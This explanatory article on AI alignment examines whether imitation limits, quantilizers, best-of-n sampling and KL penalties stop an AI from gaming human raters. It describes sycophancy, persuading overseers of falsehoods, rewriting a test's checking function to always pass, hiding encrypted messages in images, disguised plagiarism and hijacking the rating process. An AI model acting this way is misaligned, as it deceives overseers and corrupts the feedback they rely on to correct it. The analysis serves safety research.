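# Whether human-likeness constraints stop an AI from gaming or manipulating its overseer

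## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

A human-likeness constraint is any rule that bars or penalizes an AI's actions when a human would be unlikely to take them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, began proposing such rules in the mid-2010s as a safeguard for systems that learn from a person's approval. Such a system may learn to look good to the person instead of doing good work, and researchers hoped that an AI limited to roughly human behavior would be unable to do this. A related method is now common in chatbot training, where a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself that imitates human writing. It is unclear whether these constraints work, since people often flatter and mislead each other.

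Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and a rater who doesn't know that it is Canberra has to score two replies. One reads "Sydney, without a doubt." The other reads "I think it may be Canberra, but I'm not certain." The rater gives the wrong answer the higher score.

The rater here is the overseer, the person or process whose judgment the AI has to satisfy. The Sydney reply is a small case of approval hacking, which means earning a high rating through the overseer's errors or biases instead of through good work. Approval hacking doesn't require the AI to intend anything. A training process that keeps whatever scores well will keep the confident tone, even if nothing inside the system represents the rater's ignorance.

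Real raters behave much like this one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowdworkers to flag factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The crowdworkers flagged errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the two figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The cautious answers therefore contained errors about half as often as the authoritative ones, yet crowdworkers flagged errors in them about three times as often, and they got the worst overall quality ratings. The percentages are rough because the researchers' own sample had only about sixty answers per style. The cautious answers were also more accurate partly because they tended to be shorter and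 to make fewer claims that could be false.

Confident wording seems to influence people more by discouraging them from checking than by persuading them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants AI explanations of moral judgments, many with planted errors. Confident wording made participants less likely to notice an error, but barely changed their agreement with the verdict or their stated trust. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human annotators were biased against hedged wording but did not prefer emphatic certainty. In a puzzle study from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 79.0% of correct moves when the message used generic wording, and 60.1% in a small exploratory group that saw self-hedged messages. A different style of hedging in the same study made people better at telling right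 moves from wrong ones, so an overseer who marks hedging down loses useful information.

### Flattery, false persuasion and broken graders

Approval hacking is a kind of reward hacking, which *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines as exploiting a badly specified reward signal to score well without meeting the intended objective. In approval hacking, the signal is someone's judgment or a proxy for it. Approval hacking takes three forms that need different defenses.

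One way to game or manipulate an overseer is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The model agrees with or praises users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A typical sign is that it takes back a correct statement as soon as the user objects. In the financial example from *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, a model gives cautious investment advice, then endorses the risky investment after the user pushes back.

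Persuading the overseer of something false differs from flattery because it gives them a new belief, whereas flattery mostly confirms one they already hold. In episode 33 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, the AI researcher Scott Emmons describes a formal version with two conditions. The human overestimates how good the AI's behavior was, and thinks more highly of it than they would if the AI had followed the policy that is actually best. An AI could meet both conditions without lying, just by hiding a failed test.

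The remaining form exploits a mechanical flaw in the grading and doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, includes a case in which a model with access to both its solution file and the test file replaces the checking function with one that always passes. Other cases are subtler. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool, as their task requires, and then guess the answer anyway. The scoring scale may also have an odd default. In an experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a program that scored the cheerfulness of a student's replies gave an empty reply 0.5 out of 1, so silence earned a decent score.

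### Imitation and approval

Imitation is one of two simple ways to build an AI around a person's judgment without writing down a goal for it. The AI predicts what a person would do and does that. *imitation and justification*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of an AI that learns to predict moves from human games of the board game Go, then plays by sampling from its predictions. If one player in a hundred would make a certain move, the AI makes it about one time in a hundred.

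An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects a person would rate most highly. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur, that estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself, and the hypothetical Hugh can have hours, assistants and powerful computers, so Arthur may act better than Hugh could unaided.

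Imitation involves no search for high scores, so it gives the AI no reason to look for the overseer's blind spots. But Christiano notes that imitating a person can be harder than solving the task; for example, an AI may be good at arithmetic but bad at sounding human. Approval lets the AI use whatever abilities it has. But Hugh may rate some actions highly only because he doesn't understand them, and Christiano concedes that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Ryan Carey commented on Arbital that sampling from a known distribution of human actions may be safe where optimizing over the same actions is not, because optimization selects unforeseen extremes.

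Combining imitation with approval is therefore attractive. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano expected practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, so they might manipulate a user but be unable to imitate one. Approval alone is risky for such a system, and it isn't capable of pure imitation. If imitation determines the options and approval selects among them, the AI can improve on the average person, and the strangest ways of pleasing Hugh are excluded. Christiano's own proposals are variations on this idea.

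### Policies, reward models and RLHF

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply.

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Sampling from its predictions gives a policy that imitates those people. Cohen and colleagues call this the base policy, and further training must keep the model close to it. They call the behavior of the actual people the trusted policy, though they trust people only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Developers can't consult the trusted policy directly. They have a finite record of what people did and a model that predicts more of the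 same, so any constraint they impose measures distance from the model. That model may also imitate other language models. In Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert describes, the starting model learned to follow instructions from about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model for human approval after it has learned by imitation. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect human preferences, typically by asking raters which of two replies is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores any reply by predicting how humans would rate it. The language model then produces replies, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model stands in for the overseer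 during this last stage.

A reply can therefore score highly without being good if the raters misjudge it, as with Sydney, or if the reward model mispredicts the raters. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) stresses that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can learn to exploit its errors. Raters also disagree with each other. In two well-known projects the paper cites, they agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The overseer is then software, which can have bugs but can't be flattered.

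### Measuring distance from the base policy

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over every possible action x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. One way to read the number is as evidence: if the trained policy is choosing the actions, it is the average amount of evidence an onlooker gets that the base policy isn't.

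Take the Australian question again, with only the two replies possible. Say the base policy gives the confident wrong reply 1 time in 100 and the hesitant right one the other 99. After training, the model gives each reply half the time. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

If training made the confident reply certain, the divergence would be ln(1 / 0.01), about 4.61 nats. Swapping the two policies in the half-and-half case lowers the divergence to about 0.64 nats, because the sum then gives little weight to the rare reply that training made common. RLHF uses the original order, which penalizes an AI most when it often does what the base policy rarely does. If π₀ gives an action probability zero and π doesn't, the divergence is infinite. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which is called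 a KL penalty.

### Three strengths of constraint

"Only do what a human might do" can mean several things. The most permissive reading forbids only what no human would do. Anything with probability zero under the trusted policy keeps probability zero, and everything else is allowed. This would block some attacks. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) mentions one in which structured gibberish disrupted the template of an automatic evaluation and earned even trivial models high scores, and nobody answers questions that way. But the rule still allows mistakes that many people make, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. It is also hard to apply to a real language model, which gives every string at least some tiny probability, so someone has to choose the threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

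A stricter reading limits how often the AI can take actions that humans rarely take. A tight limit on KL divergence from the base policy works this way. Cohen and colleagues note that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. How unlikely depends on the size of the limit. For quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-rated fraction of the base policy's actions, it depends on the size of that fraction. Under a tight frequency rule, an AI could flatter its overseer about as often as people flatter theirs.

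Under the strictest reading, whole sequences of actions must stay human-like, which is much stricter than a step-by-step rule. Suppose people flatter in one reply out of twenty. A model that always flatters departs from them by ln 20, just under 3 nats, on each reply, so a limit of 3 nats per reply would let it flatter forever. If each reply is independent of the others, the total over a hundred replies is about 300 nats. A cap of 20 nats on the whole conversation would therefore rule out constant flattery. The same holds for a slow campaign of persuasion in which each message is ordinary but hardly anybody would write the whole series. Cohen and colleagues therefore urge people who fine-tune language models to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

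Whether a human-likeness constraint stops approval hacking depends on which of these rules is used and on the form of hacking. Even the most permissive rule blocks gibberish that breaks a grader. Constant flattery passes that rule and can pass a frequency rule applied to one reply at a time, but it fails a strict frequency rule applied to whole conversations. Occasional flattery passes all of them. An ordinary confidence trick also passes if the AI attempts it only as often as people do, because the trusted policy satisfies every rule by definition and the people behind it are sometimes dishonest.

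## The early proposals to guard approval with imitation

Paul Christiano developed many of the early ideas about approval and imitation on a blog about AI control, mostly in 2015 and 2016. He thought the dangers of an approval-directed agent were probably manageable. But he was uneasy about building a machine that searches for the highest possible rating, and he studied imitation partly as a way to avoid that search.

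### Rating actions before they happen

Hugh, the human overseer, rates an approval-directed agent's actions, not their results. In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano imagines an operator who reviews a small fraction of the AI's proposed actions before the AI takes them. The AI chooses every action to get the highest possible rating if that action were reviewed.

This timing removes one motive for manipulation. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano considers an AI that could learn more about its user by taking the user's brain apart. The user would object to that plan in advance, so an approval-directed agent wouldn't carry it out. A plan to brainwash Hugh into giving high ratings also fails, because Hugh rates the plan before it can affect him.

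Judging an action in advance also takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. Suppose an AI overseen by Hugh must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Christiano argues that Hugh doesn't need to find out where the diamond is. If he has at least as much evidence as the AI and thinks for at least as long, the AI does as well by predicting his verdict as by predicting where the diamond is. This condition matters for approval hacking because if Hugh trusts a label on one of the boxes and the AI knows the label is wrong, the AI gets a better rating by choosing the empty box.

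Ratings can also go wrong when nobody has a false belief. In an example Christiano gives on Arbital, Arthur, the AI, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses. Hugh could prevent this by giving a very bad rating to a fatal crossing and only a small penalty for needless caution.

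Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, would do half-hearted work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. This seems too optimistic, because overseers can reward concealment without meaning to. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in confident answers didn't intend to reward it, but a system trained on their ratings would learn to write in the style that hid errors best.

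*In defense of maximization* gives Christiano's clearest description of the danger. People use approval as a stand-in for good consequences, but the two are especially likely to diverge in extreme cases. The overseer, Hugh, might give the top rating to an action because he misunderstands it and expects impossibly good results. The top-rated argument might exploit human weaknesses. In an especially extreme case, just displaying the proposed action would compromise Hugh's computer and give the AI control of the ratings. An approval-maximizer would look for such actions. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that this incentive remains whenever a human views the AI's proposals, and that some researchers consider it a deal-breaker.

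Christiano didn't, partly because Hugh would have help. Other AI systems about as powerful as Arthur could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections to a proposal, or Hugh could moderate an argument between two agents with rival plans. Slightly weaker systems could check the rating process beforehand for flaws that couldn't be fixed once an attack had begun. These defenses try to make Hugh harder to fool but leave Arthur's motive intact, and Christiano also had an idea for removing it.

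### Approval for each step of the reasoning

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide what to calculate and which options to examine. If Arthur chooses these steps because they lead to a higher final rating, it has a reason to search for actions that Hugh misjudges. In the original post on approval-directed agents, Christiano proposes that Arthur instead choose each step because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for arguments he can't see through, so an agent built this way wouldn't try to exploit errors in his ratings, even though the errors would still exist.

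*Abstract approval-direction* defines V(a) as how good Hugh would consider action a, upon reflection. A designer could have every internal decision serve to maximize V for the agent's final action, or could give each internal decision i its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options at that step. Christiano prefers separate functions where feasible, but he warns that if the Vᵢ are only crude approximations derived from V, the agent may in effect go back to maximizing V.

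Christiano mentions backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each part of a neural network contributed to its final score, as a simple way to link the two. RLHF uses backpropagation and usually scores only the finished reply, so it is much closer to maximizing V than to approving each step. His answer to rating errors therefore gives little reassurance about RLHF.

It is also unclear how much step-by-step approval would help if someone did build it. Hugh can misjudge a step as easily as an action. He might well approve of "make this explanation more reassuring," and a long series of such steps could produce something misleading even if no step was meant to mislead. Approval also has to stop somewhere, since a program that had to work out Hugh's opinion before every operation would never finish doing so. Christiano suggested that approval could stop at routines weaker than the overseer,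 which would be less likely to find clever exploits. He thought the most important question for further research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is Christiano's later program for training AIs with help from earlier AIs. Byrnes doesn't think IDA would work very well, but he wants to keep the intuition about approval.

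Byrnes builds on a comparison by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that maximizes the output of its utility function has a reason to edit the function. Judging plans by its current function removes this reason, because that function generally gives a low score to plans to replace it. Likewise, an agent that maximizes a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human, and the remedy is to judge plans by what the human would think of them now.

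According to Byrnes, people sometimes work this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Tricking Hugh into thinking well of him would earn Alex real approval later. But while Alex is still considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes adds that Alex might do it anyway if other motives outweighed that imagined disapproval.

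The example makes it more plausible that an intelligent agent could have this kind of motivation. But the imagined Hugh knows that the plan is a trick because he has access to Alex's thoughts. Real overseers lack that access, as does a reward model that sees only a finished reply. Byrnes also points out that people can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans an AI would consider, so a learned substitute would have to, and its judgments might differ from theirs. The substitute would also share people's ignorance. If an AI designing new technology considered an idea in physics that no human had heard of, an imitation of its present supervisor couldn't evaluate it.

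Byrnes says he doesn't know whether any of this leads to a safe design. A commenter on the post worried that if imagined approval drifted from what is actually good, no feedback would correct it.

### A human who is easy to copy

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a September 2015 post on Arbital, Christiano argues that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits reasoners powerful enough to reproduce human behavior. Neither method suits the uneven systems he expected in practice, which could manipulate people but not imitate them.

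In his solution, the human, Hugh, looks for a way of performing the task that the AI, Arthur, can copy, instead of performing it naturally. The scheme extends generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real examples. Arthur produces the imitations, and a second AI, Eva, tries to detect them. Hugh supplies the real examples and can adapt them to what Arthur is able to copy, whereas the examples in an ordinary dataset are fixed.

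One example task is writing an explanatory document of a certain quality. Success needs no formal definition, but Eva must be able to learn to tell whether a document meets the standard. Hugh always completes the task and, within that limit, tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Arthur has no separate instruction to write a good document and only tries to make its work look like Hugh's.

Once the system is in use, a round of the game would go like this:

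1. Arthur chooses an action x. Most of the time the system simply carries it out.
2. Occasionally, either at random or because another system suspects an error, everything pauses before x takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x.
3. Hugh questions Eva, which hasn't seen x either, to learn how it will judge. He then produces his own action x′, which does what he wants and which Eva is likely to attribute to Arthur.
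4. Eva receives x and x′ and guesses which is which. A correct guess earns Eva 1 and costs Arthur 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

Arthur chooses every action to maximize its expected payoff as if a round were certain to follow, so a few rounds can shape all of its behavior. If Eva guesses correctly with probability p, Arthur's expected payoff is 1 − 2p. The best Arthur can do against a competent Eva is to make Eva's guesses no better than a coin toss, giving both an average payoff of zero.

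Christiano assumes the game reaches an equilibrium in which one of the players is stuck. If Eva is stuck, the training has worked. Hugh always succeeds and Eva can recognize failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too.

If Arthur keeps failing, Eva can tell it apart from Hugh by dividing all the successful ways of doing the task into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. Arthur can't find a way in H that it is able to carry out, nor can Hugh find one in A. Christiano says that the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can't do the task if Eva can learn such a division. Otherwise, the intersection can do the task, and the game can teach it to Arthur.

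The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. Christiano expected to need further rounds of training, with AI assistants helping Hugh, to reach Arthur's full abilities. He was less certain that this would work here than for ordinary approval-directed agents.

### Why a catastrophe would give Arthur away

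Hugh's judgment enters this game only through his own choice of how to do the task, which he makes without seeing Arthur's proposal. Nobody is trying to earn his approval, so Arthur would gain nothing from a document designed to impress or mislead him. Christiano adds that Hugh's own decisions are the only part of the process that optimizes for consequences in the outside world, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

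Eva provides a second safeguard. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, and Arthur will lose the round. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid such actions. Developers could also block any action that Eva classifies as probably Arthur's.

The argument works best for acts that people almost never commit and that are easy to recognize. Christiano makes a similar point in *Act based agents*, writing that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that they wouldn't kill the user or approve of it. Flattery is a much harder case because people do it and often like it. Eva can catch Arthur only if Arthur flatters more than Hugh does, so at best the game would hold Arthur to roughly Hugh's rate of flattery.

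### When the closest copy is a failure

Christiano's *Against mimicry* explains how imitation without Hugh's cooperation can go badly wrong. In its example, a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but the pile collapses in the other 5% of attempts. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, which the person never takes, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

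By the usual measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Its KL divergence from the person's behavior is then ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3 nats. Any chance of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. Always failing also scores better in Eva's game. If the person stacks naturally and the robot always fails, Eva has to guess only in the 5% of rounds when both piles collapse, so the robot's average payoff is −0.95. If the robot stacks slowly, Eva can always identify it, so its payoff is −1.

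The same arithmetic applies to honesty. Suppose Hugh answers questions correctly 95% of the time and bluffs the rest of the time. Arthur can't work out the answers, but it can bluff convincingly or admit that it doesn't know. Hugh never admits that he doesn't know, so Arthur imitates him most closely by bluffing every time.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do," and that nobody should want that guarantee. The robot, for example, should stack slowly and successfully, which the person never does. When an imitator can't match the person, its behavior depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach.

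Meeting halfway handles the block-stacking case by having Hugh stack slowly. He sees that Eva attributes slowly built piles to Arthur, so he starts making them himself, and soon Arthur can succeed without standing out. The bluffing case is harder because Hugh has to succeed at the task, and if success means answering correctly, his cooperation can't help an Arthur that doesn't know the answers. Hugh would have to count admitting ignorance as a success and then start admitting it himself.

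In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano notes that his game is nearly the same as a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm looks for a scoring rule that separates the expert from every strategy the learner has found so far, trains the learner to do well by that rule, and repeats. The scoring rule corresponds to Eva and the learner to Arthur. The algorithm tests the rule against all the earlier strategies because otherwise the learner and the rule could cycle forever.

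The 2004 method assumes that the expert's true aims are a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner can optimize any such sum as well as the expert can. Christiano considered what happens when the learner can't. His example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to do so. The algorithm may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. In Christiano's version, the human inspects the rule, stops collecting stars, and plays for the highest score possible while looking like an AI.

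Christiano observes that even when the 2004 method works, it never outperforms the expert and it reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that the features can measure. If the expert slightly distorts the truth to please an audience, the method would reproduce that too.

### Fooling Eva instead of Hugh

The game protects Hugh by giving Arthur a different judge, Eva, but Eva can also miss things. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that has to write an original novel. The AI could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Even a human rater far more intelligent than the AI might not notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, as Christiano had pointed out.

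Replacing the rater with Eva doesn't remove this problem. Hugh might write an original story while Arthur submits a disguised copy of someone else's. If Eva can't tell original work from derivative work, Arthur does as well by copying as it would by writing something new. Taylor and colleagues note a cruder version, in which the detecting AI understands grammar but not content. It would train the other AI to give grammatical answers, such as "Sydney, without a doubt", whether or not they were correct.

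More intelligence doesn't always help the judge. In another of the agenda's examples, an AI that draws pictures of cats hides an encrypted message in the finest detail of each image, where an ordinary picture would have random noise. Without the key, no judge can tell the message from the noise.

Christiano suggested a possible remedy for when Hugh is the judge. The AI could submit a report with its work, such as a list of the books a story draws on, though Taylor and colleagues think it is unclear what kind of report would expose offenses that nobody had thought of. Eva can't use this remedy so easily, because a record of how Arthur produced its story would reveal that Arthur wrote it, and the game depends on Eva not knowing that. Christiano recognized this and thought it made the problem harder to solve for imitation than for approval.

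Eva can also be too perceptive. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to make screwdrivers from examples but can't get the exact shades of paint. A sharp judge would reject every screwdriver on color alone, so Arthur would lose every round over something nobody cares about, and its losses would not show whether its work was any good. Christiano acknowledged that experiments with generative adversarial networks had shown that the two sides need to be roughly evenly matched.

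### Choosing among human-like actions

None of these proposals quite matches the idea people now tend to have in mind, in which an overseer or a reward model picks the best of several things a human might plausibly do. The game has no rating step. Christiano comes closest in the video game example, where the goal is an AI that plays as well as possible "without doing anything a human wouldn't." But there the human does the optimizing, by playing for a high score, and the AI copies the result.

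In an October 2015 discussion, Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, proposed restricting an AI to human-like answers, which might come from a chatbot or a fixed set. (WBEs are whole brain emulations, software copies of a person's brain.) Christiano replied that it would be more natural to train the AI until an evaluator couldn't distinguish its output from a human's. Ryan Carey thought the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behavior was a multiple-choice AI that picks from options people have suggested. Carey considered this reasonable to explore but didn't claim it would make manipulation impossible.

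The MIRI agenda treats imitation and approval as separate research topics. It describes doing what a trusted human would have done, given time to think, as "a plausible candidate" for a goal that an AI could safely optimize. An AI that optimized this goal correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the AI's capabilities. It also suggests that doing what the human would have approved of might be relatively easy to formalize without many bad side effects. But this depends on the human being able to oversee the AI adequately, which the plagiarism example puts in doubt.

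The two ideas come together under a third topic, mild optimization, where the agenda discusses the quantilizers Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer that starts from human behavior chooses among human-like actions and favors the ones that score well. But Taylor and colleagues don't commit to human behavior as the starting point. They consider choosing one the main difficulty, because a random action from, for example, the top 1% has to be good enough to solve the task, while a random action from the whole range has to be safe.

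## How much a limit on unlikely actions can prevent

Suppose the base policy copies people perfectly, so that staying close to it means staying close to people. Even then, a human-likeness constraint leaves room for approval hacking. The amount can be calculated for quantilizing, best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty, three common methods that start from the base policy and shift probability toward answers the overseer rates highly. Actual models copy people imperfectly, which weakens the results below.

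The question about Australia's capital illustrates all three. Suppose 1 in 100 human answers is a confident "Sydney," and the rater, who doesn't know the capital, scores those answers above all others. The base policy then fools the rater 1% of the time before any optimization.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of the base policy's actions. The fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of distinct actions, and common actions within it remain more likely than rare ones. With q = 1, the agent just imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the best-rated action that people ever take.

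Taylor's guarantee follows from the definition of a quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer gives every other action a probability of zero and divides the top actions' probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. An action with base probability p therefore gets p/q if it falls entirely within the top fraction. One action may straddle the cutoff, and it gets less because only part of its probability counts. No action gets more than p/q.

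With q = 0.1, the top tenth of answers includes all the "Sydney" answers, which make up 1% of the total, so the quantilizer gives a "Sydney" answer 10% of the time (1% / 10%). With q = 0.01, "Sydney" answers fill the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer gives only "Sydney" answers.

The guarantee also covers harms that nobody has thought of. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative, then

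Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. In other words, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the people it copies. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which costs at most 10 times as much as its base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. If an agent may multiply any action's probability by at most 10, it scores highest by multiplying the best-rated actions by the full 10 and dropping the rest.

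LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers often use a closely related method.

### Keeping the best of several samples

In best-of-n, the AI draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest rating. "Sydney" wins if it turns up at all. The chance that it doesn't turn up in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the rater hears it with probability

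1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An action with probability p = 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, and a 63% chance in 100. This chance never exceeds n · p, so n plays the same role as 1/q does for a quantilizer. Best-of-n is slightly safer than the matching quantilizer because some of the draws may be duplicates. For example, a 0.01-quantilizer always gives the 1% answer "Sydney," while best-of-100 misses it more than a third of the time.

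Researchers have often reported the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 3.62 for 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit. Likewise, if all the "Sydney" answers were the same sentence, the divergence could never exceed 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives that answer.

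### Paying for distance

Under a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and π₀ is the base policy. To find the best policy, define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first formula gives

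J(π) = β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, and under it each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β).

Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of "Sydney" are 1 to 99. If "Sydney" always gets 1 point more than the other answers, training multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). For β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the probability of "Sydney" is 7%. For β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148, and the probability is 60%. For β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the probability is over 99%.

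The evidence in this update is what the rater likes, not which city is the capital. Korbak and colleagues instead value the penalty because it preserves the base model's fluency and variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. But a fluent and varied model can still give the same false answer, that Sydney is the capital, in many different wordings.

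The shift is also fairly abrupt. The probability of "Sydney" reaches 10% at a β of about 0.42 and 50% at about 0.22, so roughly halving β turns an occasional mistake into the most likely answer. Developers who don't know how much extra reward the mistake earns can't tell in advance whether their β is above or below this range.

In KL terms, the whole shift is cheap. Moving "Sydney" from 1% to 90% costs

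0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 ≈ 3.82 nats.

KL divergence averages over everything the model does, whereas a quantilizer limits each action separately. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and answers "Sydney" 10% of the time. An agent limited only to the same KL divergence could answer "Sydney" about 64% of the time.

The table compares the 1% mistake with one that people make once in a million answers. In both cases, the mistake scores higher than every other answer. Where the size of the gap matters, it is 1 point.

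| Method | If 1% of human answers fool the rater | If one in a million does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 1 in 62,500 |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 7% | 1 in 135,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 60% | 1 in 6,700 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | over 99% | 1 in 46 |

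### What stays rare and what spreads

All three methods multiply the base policy's probabilities, so anything that people never do keeps a probability of zero.

Total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, does not have this property. Cohen and colleagues compare it with KL divergence and prove that when an agent maximizes reward under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit of 0.1 would let the agent move 10 percentage points of probability from its worst-rated actions to the best-rated one, even if no human has ever taken that action.

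A limit on unlikely actions can also effectively rule out actions that are merely very unhumanlike. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a reward model would rate as highly as possible. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model they used as a base. Giving that string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A model allowed 13 nats of divergence could make a common human mistake every time and still be far below the limit.

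Even without a constraint, an answer's rarity gives some protection against errors in its reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, the standard way to train language models on a reward, in which an answer's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. The paper compares training on a correct reward with training on one that is wrong only for a set of unlikely answers. If those answers start out rare enough, the two policies stay close together for a limited time.

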